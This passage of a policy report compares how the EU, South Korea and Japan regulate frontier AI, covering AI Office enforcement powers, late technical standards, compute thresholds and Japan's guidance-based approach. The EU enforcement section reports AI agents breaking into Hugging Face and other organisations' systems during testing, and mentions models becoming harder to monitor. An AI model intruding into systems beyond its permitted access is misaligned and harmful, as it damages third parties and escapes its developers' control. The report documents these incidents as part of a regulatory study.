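Like California's law, however, the chapter lets each company choose much of the standard it will be judged by. Martino Lena gives an example from OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous request during a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. She considers this defensible but points out that it is a choice about which kind of error to risk, and that nothing requires the company to present it as a choice.

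The way refusals are counted can greatly change a model's score. Suppose a model faces 100 dangerous tasks, completes 40, fails 20 and refuses 40. It scores 80% if refusals count as successes and 40% if they count as failures. If a company's next tier of risk starts at 60%, the model reaches that tier only under the first rule. Martino Lena wants the AI Office to keep a public list of the points where companies make such choices, so that outsiders can compare those choices. The list would not set a fixed standard, which she thinks would be overly optimistic while the technology changes so fast.

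### The AI Office when enforcement began

The office had few people for the job. Its evaluation unit had 36, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Three days later, McNeil reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. In September, the New York Times counted about 40 people in the AI safety unit, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). These counts may describe much the same group. Britain's AI Security Institute, by comparison, had more than a hundred technical experts.

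Frazier and Rozenshtein counted six frontier releases in three months, or 24 a year. At that rate, 36 people would have one and a half person-years for each new model if they did no work on older models or incidents. The Act lets the Commission appoint outside experts to run evaluations, which should help. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

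Its legal powers are much stronger than its staffing. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, lists the articles that became enforceable on 2 August.

| Article | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and require access to it |
| 93 | Require changes, restrict a model, or have it withdrawn or recalled |
| 101 | Fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

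A company with €20 billion in turnover could face an EU fine of up to €600 million, whereas California can seek at most $1 million per violation under SB 53. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models* that refusing to answer a request can also lead to a fine. A fined company can appeal to the EU's courts, which can cancel the fine or change its amount.

The Commission doesn't license models, so a developer can release one without the AI Office's approval. The office can intervene after release, and its access power under Article 92 can extend to source code. American officials used an export rule to get a similar result in June, but in Europe a developer can at least read in advance which article would apply and what the maximum penalty is.

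### The first requests

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, described supervision before August 2026 as "very cooperative". The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, 22 days after its powers took effect.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had sent requests for information to some developers of the most advanced models, whom she didn't name (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). She said it had not sent requests to others because it had already been talking closely with them. The questions covered how companies stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they handle outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release.

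The AI Office also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. These companies had not published the required summary of training data or had ignored informal questions. This may have been the easier part of the job, since an official can see whether a summary is missing without testing anything.

The summer's incidents were a harder test. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and on 31 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered three other organisations' systems during testing. According to 高, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from "a corporate blog post". However, Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the attack under the Act.

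*KI-Angriffe* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reports that by 9 October the Commission had demanded information from both companies about such attacks. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of a Euronews story, adds that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Virkkunen's description of these requests closely matches the August questions, so some of the October coverage may concern the same letters.

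In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information on how many incidents had happened, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that by 6 December the Commission was assessing the replies and could open formal investigations that month. The companies had made their disclosures over four months earlier.

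The German member of Parliament Axel Voss, an ally of the Commission's president, said in the autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted. Legal caution may explain some of the delay. The Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market, and both companies' incidents happened during tests. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents.

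There are at least two arguments that it does. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that attacks another company's live systems is operating in real-world conditions in the ordinary sense, even if nobody meant it to. The exemption is also harder to apply if the model in the test was already on sale in Europe. One of the two OpenAI models involved was Sol, the company's flagship at the time. A company could reply that "real-world testing" means a planned trial, and that an accident inside a test doesn't turn it into one. The drafters in 2023 thought of testing as something that happens before a product can do harm.

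### Waiting for Mythos

The EU also had trouble getting access to Claude Mythos Preview, the model that worried officials most. Britain's AI Security Institute had published its findings on the model by mid-April, but the EU was still negotiating access when Anthropic launched the successor, Mythos 5, in June.

AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reported that a Commission spokesman confirmed on 10 September that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had received Mythos 5 and was testing it. The confirmation came 156 days after the first Mythos announcement and 93 days after the release of Mythos 5. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the wait as five months of negotiations, while other reports put it at about three months, measured from the release of Mythos 5. ENISA already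 had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra.

Anthropic had promised access to Mythos 5 three months earlier, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026). The American export order lasted 18 days, so it explains only part of the delay. Mythos 5 stayed limited to vetted American organisations afterwards, so Washington may have kept an informal say in who could use it. Nieuws.nl also reports months of intense negotiation over how far ENISA could use the model.

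ENISA is allowed to test Mythos 5, and the stated purpose is to evaluate the model's cyber capabilities and security defences, according to The News International's *EU cybersecurity agency granted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model for testing* (2026). At the time, ENISA had no access to the newer Mythos 5.1. Neither side appears to have published how long the access lasts or whether ENISA may share its results with the AI Office.

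Sharing matters because the agreement announced in September gave access to ENISA, which can't enforce the AI Act as the AI Office can. The gap between expertise and authority is milder than in Washington, since both bodies work within the same EU system and the Commission took part in the talks. But if ENISA found a serious danger, the AI Office might still have to obtain its own access or evidence before it could restrict the model.

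By then the Commission had held the power to demand access for over five weeks, but it got access to Mythos 5 by negotiating instead, possibly because the power covers providers that put their models on the European market, and Anthropic wasn't offering Mythos 5 there in the ordinary way. A company that holds back its most dangerous model can therefore keep it further from European inspectors than a model it sells to everyone. Hungary has since proposed putting EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories, which would address this if the companies agreed.

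### Were the rules predictable?

Few governments have given AI developers as much notice as the EU. It published the final Act on 12 July 2024, more than a year before the duties for new models began and more than two years before the first possible fine. International trade guidance recommends six months' notice. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause, but the Commission refused. Lawmakers later postponed the Act's high-risk duties but did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

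The main objection is that companies knew the start date long before they understood what the duties meant. The final code came out 23 days before the duties began, and the Commission's guidelines on who counts as a provider followed on 18 July, 15 days before the start.

Those guidelines settled some basic questions. For example, they treat a company that modifies somebody else's model as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose a German software firm uses $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to adapt a model that took $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to train. That is a sixth of the original compute, so the firm doesn't take on a provider's duties. In June 2025 it couldn't have known this, and it might already have paid for the documentation those duties require.

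The objection is strong for August 2025 but weaker for August 2026. Companies had seen three drafts of the code and then had a full year to adjust before the Commission could fine them. The largest developers already had their own safety frameworks, as they did when California passed its law. Smaller firms that took no part in the drafting and had no staff to follow a thousand-person consultation had a harder time.

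Companies still can't predict how the AI Office will judge their answers. In an open letter that Uuk summarised in November, several civil society groups complained that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results. More staff would make enforcement more credible and probably more predictable, because an office that can repeat a company's tests needs to rely less on impressions. The question of testing accidents needs lawyers instead. If the Commission opens a case against OpenAI or Anthropic, it will have to take a position on the exemption, and the company can then ask a court to overrule the Commission.

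## Europe's late technical standards and the postponed high-risk rules

The European Union postponed the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" uses of AI through a regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of those duties were due to apply.

The postponed duties cover AI used in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. They apply to a CV-sorting program whether it runs on a frontier model or a simpler one, so the postponement is only indirect evidence about frontier models. It matters here because the law relied on outside experts for its technical detail, and they finished late.

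### What the Act leaves to standards

Article 15 of the Act requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. It doesn't specify a figure or a test, and no single figure would suit both a hiring tool and a medical scanner.

European product laws set "essential requirements" and leave the technical detail to harmonised standards, as the European Commission explained in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Lawmakers have used this approach since 1985. Companies don't have to follow the standards. But once the Commission has listed a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gains a presumption of conformity, so authorities treat its product as meeting the requirements the standard covers.

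Suppose a company sells CV-sorting software in five EU countries. Without a standard, it must choose its own way to measure accuracy across different groups of applicants, and may have to defend that choice to five national authorities. A listed standard would let it run the prescribed tests instead, keep the records and show them if asked.

As a fallback, the Act allows the Commission to write "common specifications" itself. In its reply, the Commission said it had no plans to do so, though it might issue guidance to fill the gaps.

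### Who writes them

The Commission gave the work to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries. They had already set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The national bodies appoint the committee's hundreds of experts, who draft the standards in working groups.

The experts work by consensus, which in standards work means they must deal with any sustained objection from an important group but need not agree unanimously. A finished draft goes to a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national body. The national bodies then hold a formal vote. If the standard passes, the Commission checks it against the Act before listing it in the Official Journal.

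Seven Commission officials follow the committee as non-voting observers. They can explain the law and warn that a draft will fail the final check, but they can't write the technical content. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of technical detail and how the standards fitted together. The Commission therefore had enough expertise to identify the problems, but had to wait for others to fix them.

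Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large technology companies dominated the committee. The Commission pointed to a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee. That is weak evidence, because the membership list doesn't name members' employers and an "independent" expert may have corporate clients. However, a small-business group leads the working group on risk and quality management.

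The campaigners wanted the committee to follow the conflict-of-interest rules that apply to the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission replied that these rules would exclude companies that make AI systems, and that the committee would lose much of the technical knowledge it needs. In her decision of 25 November, recorded in her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the European Ombudsman found no maladministration but urged the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open.

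### Why they were late

The standards were due in August 2025. In April 2025, Euronews (2025) reported that they would not be ready until 2026, the year the high-risk duties were to begin. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted "exceptional" measures to speed up the work, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

The first delays came before much drafting had started. In 2024 the Commission's research body, the Joint Research Centre, found that experts had struggled to agree on which standards to write and what each should cover. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, says the standards bodies also had limited resources and an already tight timetable. He describes JTC 21 as one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory, and notes that parts of the Act had no equivalent in existing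 international work. In a blog post for the AI Standards Hub, Smith recounts that the experts later argued about working methods and who could take part.

Lawmakers also contributed to the delay. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act was final, and had to amend the request in 2025.

Adopting ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard on managing AI, might have saved time. The Commission rejected it for the Act's quality-management duty because its concept of risk differed fundamentally from the Act's. ISO management standards generally treat risk as uncertainty about an organisation's own objectives, whereas the Act is concerned with harm to other people. A lender could manage its own risks well while its software unfairly refused loans.

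### One standard from start to finish

The committee instead wrote EN 18286, a quality management standard that covers how a company organises the development, documentation and upkeep of its AI systems. As CMS explains, it defines quality by compliance and the protection of people rather than by customer satisfaction. It was the first of the Act's standards to reach public enquiry and the first to be finished.

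| Stage of EN 18286 | Date | Months after the request |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's request | 22 May 2023 | 0 |
| Approval of the work item | October 2024 | 17 |
| Start of public enquiry | 30 October 2025 | 29 |
| Close of formal vote | 11 June 2026 | 37 |
| Adoption | 12 July 2026 | 38 |
| Legal effect through the Official Journal | 14 October 2026 | 41 |

The request date comes from a letter by the European Ombudsman, the approval date from Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, and the last two dates from Digital Policy Alert. The draft reached enquiry 50 days late, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286* then listed a publication date of 31 January 2027. The last stages went much faster than planned. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) shows that the formal vote closed almost six months before its deadline, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced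 publication on 30 July.

The experts formally drafted the text for only about 12 of the 41 months, between the approval of the work item and the public enquiry. The other steps took about 29 months, so the text would have missed the August 2025 target even if drafting had taken no time. The split is approximate because some informal drafting probably took place before the approval, but it suggests that procedure caused more of the delay than technical difficulty did.

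The code of practice for general-purpose models supports this reading. Its independent chairs could settle the text without everyone's agreement, and they finished it in just over nine months. The comparison is imperfect, because the code concerns far fewer companies and has less legal effect than the standards.

EN 18286 may also give companies less protection than they expect. The Commission's amended request, in a copy published by IBF Solutions, describes the presumption of conformity as covering Articles 9 to 15 of the Act (European Commission), but quality management, the subject of EN 18286, is in Article 17. Companies also need the standards on matters such as risk management and cybersecurity, which had not been published when EN 18286 appeared.

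### From a floating date to a fixed one

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would amend the Act as part of a larger package of digital laws, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. At that point the most advanced standard was due six months after the first high-risk duties were to begin.

CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* describes the Commission's plan to start the duties after confirming that standards, common specifications or guidelines were available. The duties would have started six months after that confirmation for uses such as hiring, and 12 months after it for AI in products such as medical devices. If the confirmation never came, they would have started on a final date.

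Parliament and the Council removed this link in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) and kept only the Commission's final dates.

| Type of system | Original start | Commission's proposal | Start finally adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 6 months after confirmation, by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after confirmation, by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |

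Under the Commission's proposal, if it had confirmed on 1 March 2027 that the standards were ready, the hiring rules would have started on 1 September 2027, three months earlier than they now will. But companies would have had only six months' notice of the exact day. The lawmakers gave up the chance of an earlier start in return for certainty about the date. If the standards are delayed again, the duties will begin without them, on the same date as they would have under the proposal.

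Parliament approved the text on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the high-risk rules were originally due to apply. For more than seven months after the November 2025 proposal, a company selling hiring software had to decide whether to prepare for a legal deadline that would probably be postponed. It could have guessed the new dates when the proposal came out, but could not safely rely on them until the following summer.

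### The case for more time

According to the regulation's recitals, which give the reasons for the law, the high-risk rules were postponed because the standards were late, other guidance was lacking, and member states were slow to set up the national authorities that will enforce the rules. Without the delay, some companies would have faced unclear duties and had no regulator to ask about them.

Companies that started complying before the standards were ready could have had to pay for some of the work twice. Suppose a vendor spends €500,000 on testing and record-keeping based on its own reading of the Act, then another €200,000 to redo part of the work because the standard requires different records. A large bank can absorb that cost more easily than a start-up. National authorities might also have interpreted the same vague duty differently, so a system acceptable in one country could have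 been unlawful in another.

Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks welcomed the extra time, although from August they still had to tell customers when they were dealing with a chatbot.

### The case against

The duties were vague but known. The Act had been public since July 2024, the standards were always optional, and companies could read the draft of EN 18286 nine months before the original deadline. In the example above, the vendor that prepared on time spends €700,000, while a rival that ignored the deadline spends only €500,000, and spends it later. This gives both a reason to delay preparing for the next deadline.

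A rule for existing products increases the reward for waiting. A company that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin can keep selling the same type and model without complying, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A vendor that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore still sell it in 2029 without complying, while a competitor that launches in January 2028 must meet every requirement. The postponement gave companies 16 more months to qualify for this exemption. The damage is limited because systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030, and because AI companies change their products often, which could end the exemption. But the regulation doesn't specify whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change.

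The delay leaves job applicants and borrowers with less protection. Discrimination and data-protection laws still apply to them, but those laws mostly help people after a decision has harmed them, whereas the Act requires a company to look for bias before it sells the system.

Other critics of the changes think the Act is too strict. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". She objects to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and a later start date leaves most of them in place.

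Moving the date may also affect how the committee behaves. Some of its experts work for companies that the duties will bind, and those companies have now seen late standards delay the law. The published explanations for the delay don't include deliberate stalling. But the Commission's original proposal would have strengthened the incentive to stall, because each month of delay in the standards could have delayed the duties too. The fixed dates remove that link, as long as companies believe the dates will hold.

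Some postponement was reasonable, because even the first standard gained legal effect 73 days after the original start date. But the EU could have let the duties begin on time and waited a year before imposing fines, as it did for general-purpose models. That would have preserved some of the benefit of preparing for companies that had already done so, and required the rest to start.

The new dates are not fully secure either. The recitals say the Commission should have supporting measures ready "in due time", but they set no date for the standards. The Commission's template for monitoring systems after sale is due on 2 September 2027, only three months before the hiring rules begin. The standards bodies also have more to do, because the Commission must now ask them for standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and older product laws together, according to the Future of Life Institute's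 *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

### What changes for frontier developers

The Omnibus affects frontier developers more directly by changing who supervises them. If one company develops both a general-purpose model and a system based on it, the EU's AI Office now supervises that system in most cases. OpenAI would answer to the AI Office for a hiring tool built on its own model, while a German start-up selling a similar tool built on OpenAI's model would normally answer to a national authority. National authorities still supervise systems in some fields, including critical infrastructure and law enforcement.

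This gives more decisions to the EU office that knows most about these models. Its powers over these systems include inspecting company premises. But the change also adds work for an office that already had few staff for its duties.

Developers might one day ask for harmonised standards on testing frontier models as well. A quality-management standard can still be relevant after a 41-month process because it mostly concerns how a company organises its work. A standard that prescribed a particular hacking test would become outdated much faster, since models have beaten even the hardest of the British institute's practice networks.

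## South Korea's AI Basic Act and Japan's AI Promotion Act

The European Union left the technical detail of its high-risk rules to private standards bodies, while South Korea left such detail to a ministry. Japan's law imposes few duties, so it needs little such detail. Career officials did much of the drafting in both South Korea and Japan, so the two cases help test whether officials can set and update rules faster than legislators.

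South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, 757 days after ChatGPT's release. The act took effect on 22 January 2026 (day 1,149). Japan's parliament passed its AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025 (day 910), and the whole act was in force by 1 September (day 1,006), according to TIMEWELL, a Japanese company. Japan passed its act later than South Korea but brought it into force sooner, though the Japanese act has no fines.

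### Who wrote the Korean law

The South Korean government formally introduces only about 6% of the country's statutes. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) explains that ministries often have legislators introduce their bills, which avoids a public notice period and an impact assessment. The Ministry of Science and ICT had one of its own agencies draft the AI law. Between 2020 and 2023, it also set up four successive task forces made up mainly of practising lawyers, academics and other specialists.

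South Korea's first attempt at an AI law lapsed in 2024, when the Assembly's term ended. The ministry had wanted the law to include the principle of allowing AI first and regulating it later, but campaign groups and the National Human Rights Commission objected. The next Assembly dropped the principle, merged nineteen bills into one and passed it a month later.

The ministry's regulatory experience was mostly in telecoms. It had absorbed the former telecoms regulator, and that side of the ministry took charge of AI. The Assembly committee that reviewed the bill spends much of its energy on disputes over public broadcasting. Eleven of its twenty members were former journalists, and three had a background in science or technology.

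Park, a law professor in Seoul, thinks the ministry put speed ahead of quality and chose a broad law to extend its own authority. He has a stake in the argument because he had advised the ministry against copying the EU and belongs to the presidential AI council that later criticised the act. But the minutes support his claim about haste. They record the chairman of another committee arguing in December 2024 for passing the bill at once and fixing it later through amendments.

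In April 2025 Hwang Jeong-a, one of the few former scientists on the reviewing committee, proposed delaying the act for three years, but the proposal failed. Hwang's position fits the idea that people with technical training tend to recommend waiting, though one legislator is weak evidence.

### A number set by decree

Article 32 of the act covers AI systems whose training computation reaches a threshold set by presidential decree. The ministry's decree puts it at $10^{26}$ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold.

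The threshold probably came from California's SB 1047, a vetoed bill that used the same figure and that Park says partly inspired the article. If so, the ministry borrowed a technical number just as a legislature could have. The choice also spared domestic companies, because no Korean model had reached that level when the decree came out. By comparison, Park cites estimates of $3.8 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and $5 \times 10^{26}$ for xAI's Grok 4.

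The decree adds two conditions. The system must use state-of-the-art technology, and its risks must be capable of broadly and significantly affecting people's lives, safety or basic rights. A company that trains a model with $2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP can tell that it has passed the numerical test, but it has to guess how officials will apply the other two conditions. In return, the rule's coverage partly adjusts as technology advances. If the same model is far behind the frontier in 2029, it should no longer count as state of the art, and the rule could stop applying to its developer without anyone amending the decree.

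A developer that meets all three conditions must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. It must also set up a way to monitor and respond to safety accidents, and send the results to the ministry. On the day the act took effect, Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, reported that officials considered these duties a world first. South Korea was the first country to bring such duties into force, but the EU's had begun the previous August and California's three weeks before South Korea's.

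ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) criticises the threshold as blunt and the reporting as a burden that focuses on process instead of how systems perform. Park, like Ansari, objects that the threshold leaves out the computation a model uses while answering. The ministry could respond by lowering the number, but that would also bring in many ordinary models. It probably couldn't count the computation used for answers, because the Assembly delegated only the number, and the statute refers to computation for "learning".

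### Whether companies knew in time

IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that the statute had been public for more than a year when it took effect, but gave little detail on what the duties covered or which companies they applied to. The decree, ministry notices and guidelines provided that detail.

| Step | Date | Days before the act took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly passes the act | 26 December 2024 | 392 |
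| Ministry releases a draft decree | 8 September 2025 | 136 |
| Ministry releases draft notices and guidelines | 17 September 2025 | 127 |
| Formal comment period opens | 12 November 2025 | 71 |
| Comment period closes | 22 December 2025 | 31 |
| Ministry issues the final decree | 21 January 2026 | 1 |
| Ministry issues the final guidelines | 22 January 2026 | 0 |

Bae, Kim & Lee's *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines* (2025) gives the September dates, and The Asia Business Daily's *Enforcement Decree of AI Basic Act Open for Public Comment* gives the dates of the comment period. The ministry had planned to finish the decree by December, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*.

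A frontier developer could prepare reasonably well even though the decree was finalised late. The September package already used the $10^{26}$ figure (Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*), and the ministry later announced that it would finalise the decree largely as drafted (MLex's *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*).

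Companies affected by the act's separate rules on "high-impact" uses, such as hiring and lending, had a harder time. If a retailer buys software to choose among job applicants, someone familiar with the EU's law would expect the statute to give the retailer duties towards those applicants. The ministry's guidelines treat the retailer as a "user", whom the software's developer must protect. But the guidelines don't bind judges, and Park thinks a court could well read the statute the other way. A retailer that relies on the guidelines may therefore find out years later that it had duties to the applicants.

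The presidential council shared some of these complaints. In its action plan, the council said developers should have had enough time to prepare after the rules became final. It had considered postponing the act, but a delay would have needed the Assembly's agreement, so it settled for amending the act afterwards.

### The first year

The ministry compensated for the late rules with a one-year grace period. Until early 2027, it is not imposing fines and is investigating only serious cases, such as those involving deaths or human rights abuses. Companies had some warning, because the September draft had mentioned a possible grace period.

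Even then, the maximum fine will be 30 million won (about $20,000), a fiftieth of what California can seek for a single violation. The ministry can also order a company to correct or suspend a service, which would usually cost a large developer far more than the fine.

Amazon's cloud business, which South Korea's AI Basic Act affects, praised the act for putting guidance before punishment, according to 심 (2026) in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례*. When the act's draft decree opened for comment, campaigners called the regulation "virtually non-existent", while industry representatives said it would harm competitiveness, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI basic Act spark backlash* (2025).

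With fines on hold, most activity in 2026 concerned changes to the law. The Assembly had amended the act twice before it took effect (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2026). The second amendment passed on 30 December 2025, and its provisions on public-sector use of AI needed a revised decree. The ministry published a draft of the decree on 21 May 2026, to take effect on 21 July (Shin & Kim, *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고*, 2026).

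The whole process took 203 days from the Assembly's vote, while the ministry's step took 61, so decrees can change quickly. But the revision dealt with matters such as public procurement and help for people with poor access to AI, and the ministry doesn't appear to have used the same power to revisit the compute threshold.

Legislators were more willing to take up frontier risk. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August. One would let the state designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety, regardless of how much compute was used to train them. Another would make companies set limits in advance on what their AI agents may do. A further amendment, which Newspim reported in October, requires publicly funded projects to share their AI training data.

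On 6 November the presidential council decided that ministries should normally amend existing laws before proposing new ones, and clarify companies' duties before adding to them. It made an exception for serious threats to life or basic rights that existing law can't handle. *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026) reports as background that legislators had introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous four-year term. The council also set up a task force on cyber resilience, with a deadline of March 2027, and one on superintelligence, with a deadline of June 2027.

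Ten days later, a lawyer at a large Seoul firm was still complaining that it was unclear which companies had which duties (김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*).

### What Korean officials can see

South Korea's AI Safety Institute has a statutory basis, which British ministers promised for their own institute but never delivered. The Korean institute's main task under the act so far has been to draft the guideline on how frontier developers should meet Article 32. Park finds the guideline broad and ambiguous, and wants clearer duties.

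Under Article 32, officials receive a company's account of its own risk work. The article doesn't require the company to hand over the model, so officials who doubt a report would need an investigation or the developer's cooperation to check it. Outside the United States, only Britain's institute had early access to Claude Mythos Preview, so the Korean institute couldn't make its own assessment of the model that most worried other governments. This weakness would matter more under the bill on designating dangerous models, because somebody would have to decide which models are dangerous.

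### Japan's law without fines

Japan's act mostly sets duties for the government. Oh-Ebashi (2025) lists the main ones: officials must prepare guidelines in line with international standards (Article 13), investigate cases of harm or risk and advise businesses on them (Article 16), and write a Basic Plan for AI that the Cabinet approves (Article 18). Under the act, companies are expected to cooperate. The act contains no compute threshold, so there was none to delegate or revise.

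The prime minister heads Japan's AI Strategy Headquarters, which coordinates national AI policy and includes every Cabinet minister. Elected leaders therefore have the authority, but ministries supply most of the policy content, with advice from a panel of experts.

Japan's government kept to its timetable. Hogan Lovells (2025) reported in June that the government planned to set up the headquarters by autumn and produce a Basic Plan by winter. The headquarters was making decisions by 12 September, and the Cabinet adopted the plan on 23 December. On 31 March 2026, a week before the Mythos announcement, the economy and communications ministries updated their guidelines for businesses and covered AI agents explicitly for the first time, according to TIMEWELL.

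### Japan's response to AI hacking

Japan's government had meant to revise its Basic Plan about once a year, but the Cabinet Office published *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) less than seven months after the first. The second plan is dated 14 July, 98 days after the Mythos announcement. Its passages on cyberattacks refer to "highly capable frontier AI" without naming a model, so it is hard to tell how far Mythos in particular prompted them.

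The plan relies on a cybersecurity package called Project YATA-Shield. Officials will warn software vendors and operators of critical infrastructure, test stronger defences in fields such as finance before extending them to others, and use frontier models to look for flaws in important government systems. These measures are all defensive, and the plan puts no new duties on the companies that build the models, though the government promises to keep the AI Promotion Act under review.

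It also gives a larger role to Japan's AI Safety Institute, which evaluates models and is to study their cyber capabilities. The government promises to "fundamentally strengthen" the institute by hiring technical staff and building test environments. According to TIMEWELL, the target is 200 people, about the size of Britain's institute. The Cabinet Office also wants a mechanism to incorporate the institute's findings into ministries' rules and guidelines, which suggests the existing links were weak.

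Japan may find it harder to get access to the most capable models than to find staff. It can plan to inspect its networks with these models, but, as with Mythos 5, the US government and the developers decide whether Japan gets them.

### Is guidance enough?

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* explains that Japan deliberately avoided strict rules and penalties because its AI investment and use were low and it didn't want to discourage either. Hiroki Habuka of Kyoto University, quoted by ManageEngine, defends the act as a way for the whole government to respond quickly, with the Cabinet Office as a "control tower". The second plan came early, which supports his point about speed. Officials can also write frank, detailed guidance when a mistake won't lead to an unfair fine.

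*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) points out that voluntary guidance can be more detailed than a statute yet carry no penalty for an organisation that ignores it. Japan's legislators also had some doubts, and after passing the act, both chambers adopted a non-binding resolution asking for stronger measures against deepfakes, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

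The effect of a fine probably depends on the company. A Japanese supplier that sells to ministries and banks has good commercial reasons to follow official guidance, so a fine might add little. An American frontier developer has fewer such ties, but a Japanese fine, like a British law, couldn't apply to a model its developer didn't offer in the country.

Penalties would matter more after a model is on sale. If an agent running on it broke into a Japanese hospital's network, the government could investigate under Article 16, ask the developer for information and publish what it found. A developer that refused to answer would risk its reputation but not a fine, whereas the EU can fine a company for refusing.

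## Measured effects of expertise in drug approval and rulemaking

Governments have made too few decisions about frontier AI to analyze statistically. However, researchers have studied thousands of decisions by drug regulators and American rule-writing agencies to estimate how staff, deadlines and procedure affect speed and quality.

### The 1992 bargain on drug reviews

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new medicines. For the two decades before 1992 it had no deadlines, and critics complained more about how long it took to approve drugs than about the drugs it refused. In 1991 a review took 33 months on average, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

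Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies paid fees that the FDA used to hire reviewers, and in return the FDA agreed to review each application within a set time of its submission (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*). The limit was six months for "priority" drugs, which offer a significant improvement or treat a disease with no satisfactory therapy, and 12 months for standard drugs, which Congress cut to 10 in 1997.

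The FDA had to meet the time limit for nine drugs in ten. It faced no legal penalty for lateness, but Congress had to renew the fees every five years and considered the agency's punctuality when it did. By 2008 the fees paid for about half of the $680 million the FDA spent reviewing new drugs, so many reviewers could have lost their jobs if the agency had a poor record.

Average review time had fallen to 19 months by 2001. The law introduced money and deadlines together, so this drop alone can't show which of them shortened reviews.

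### More staff, faster approvals

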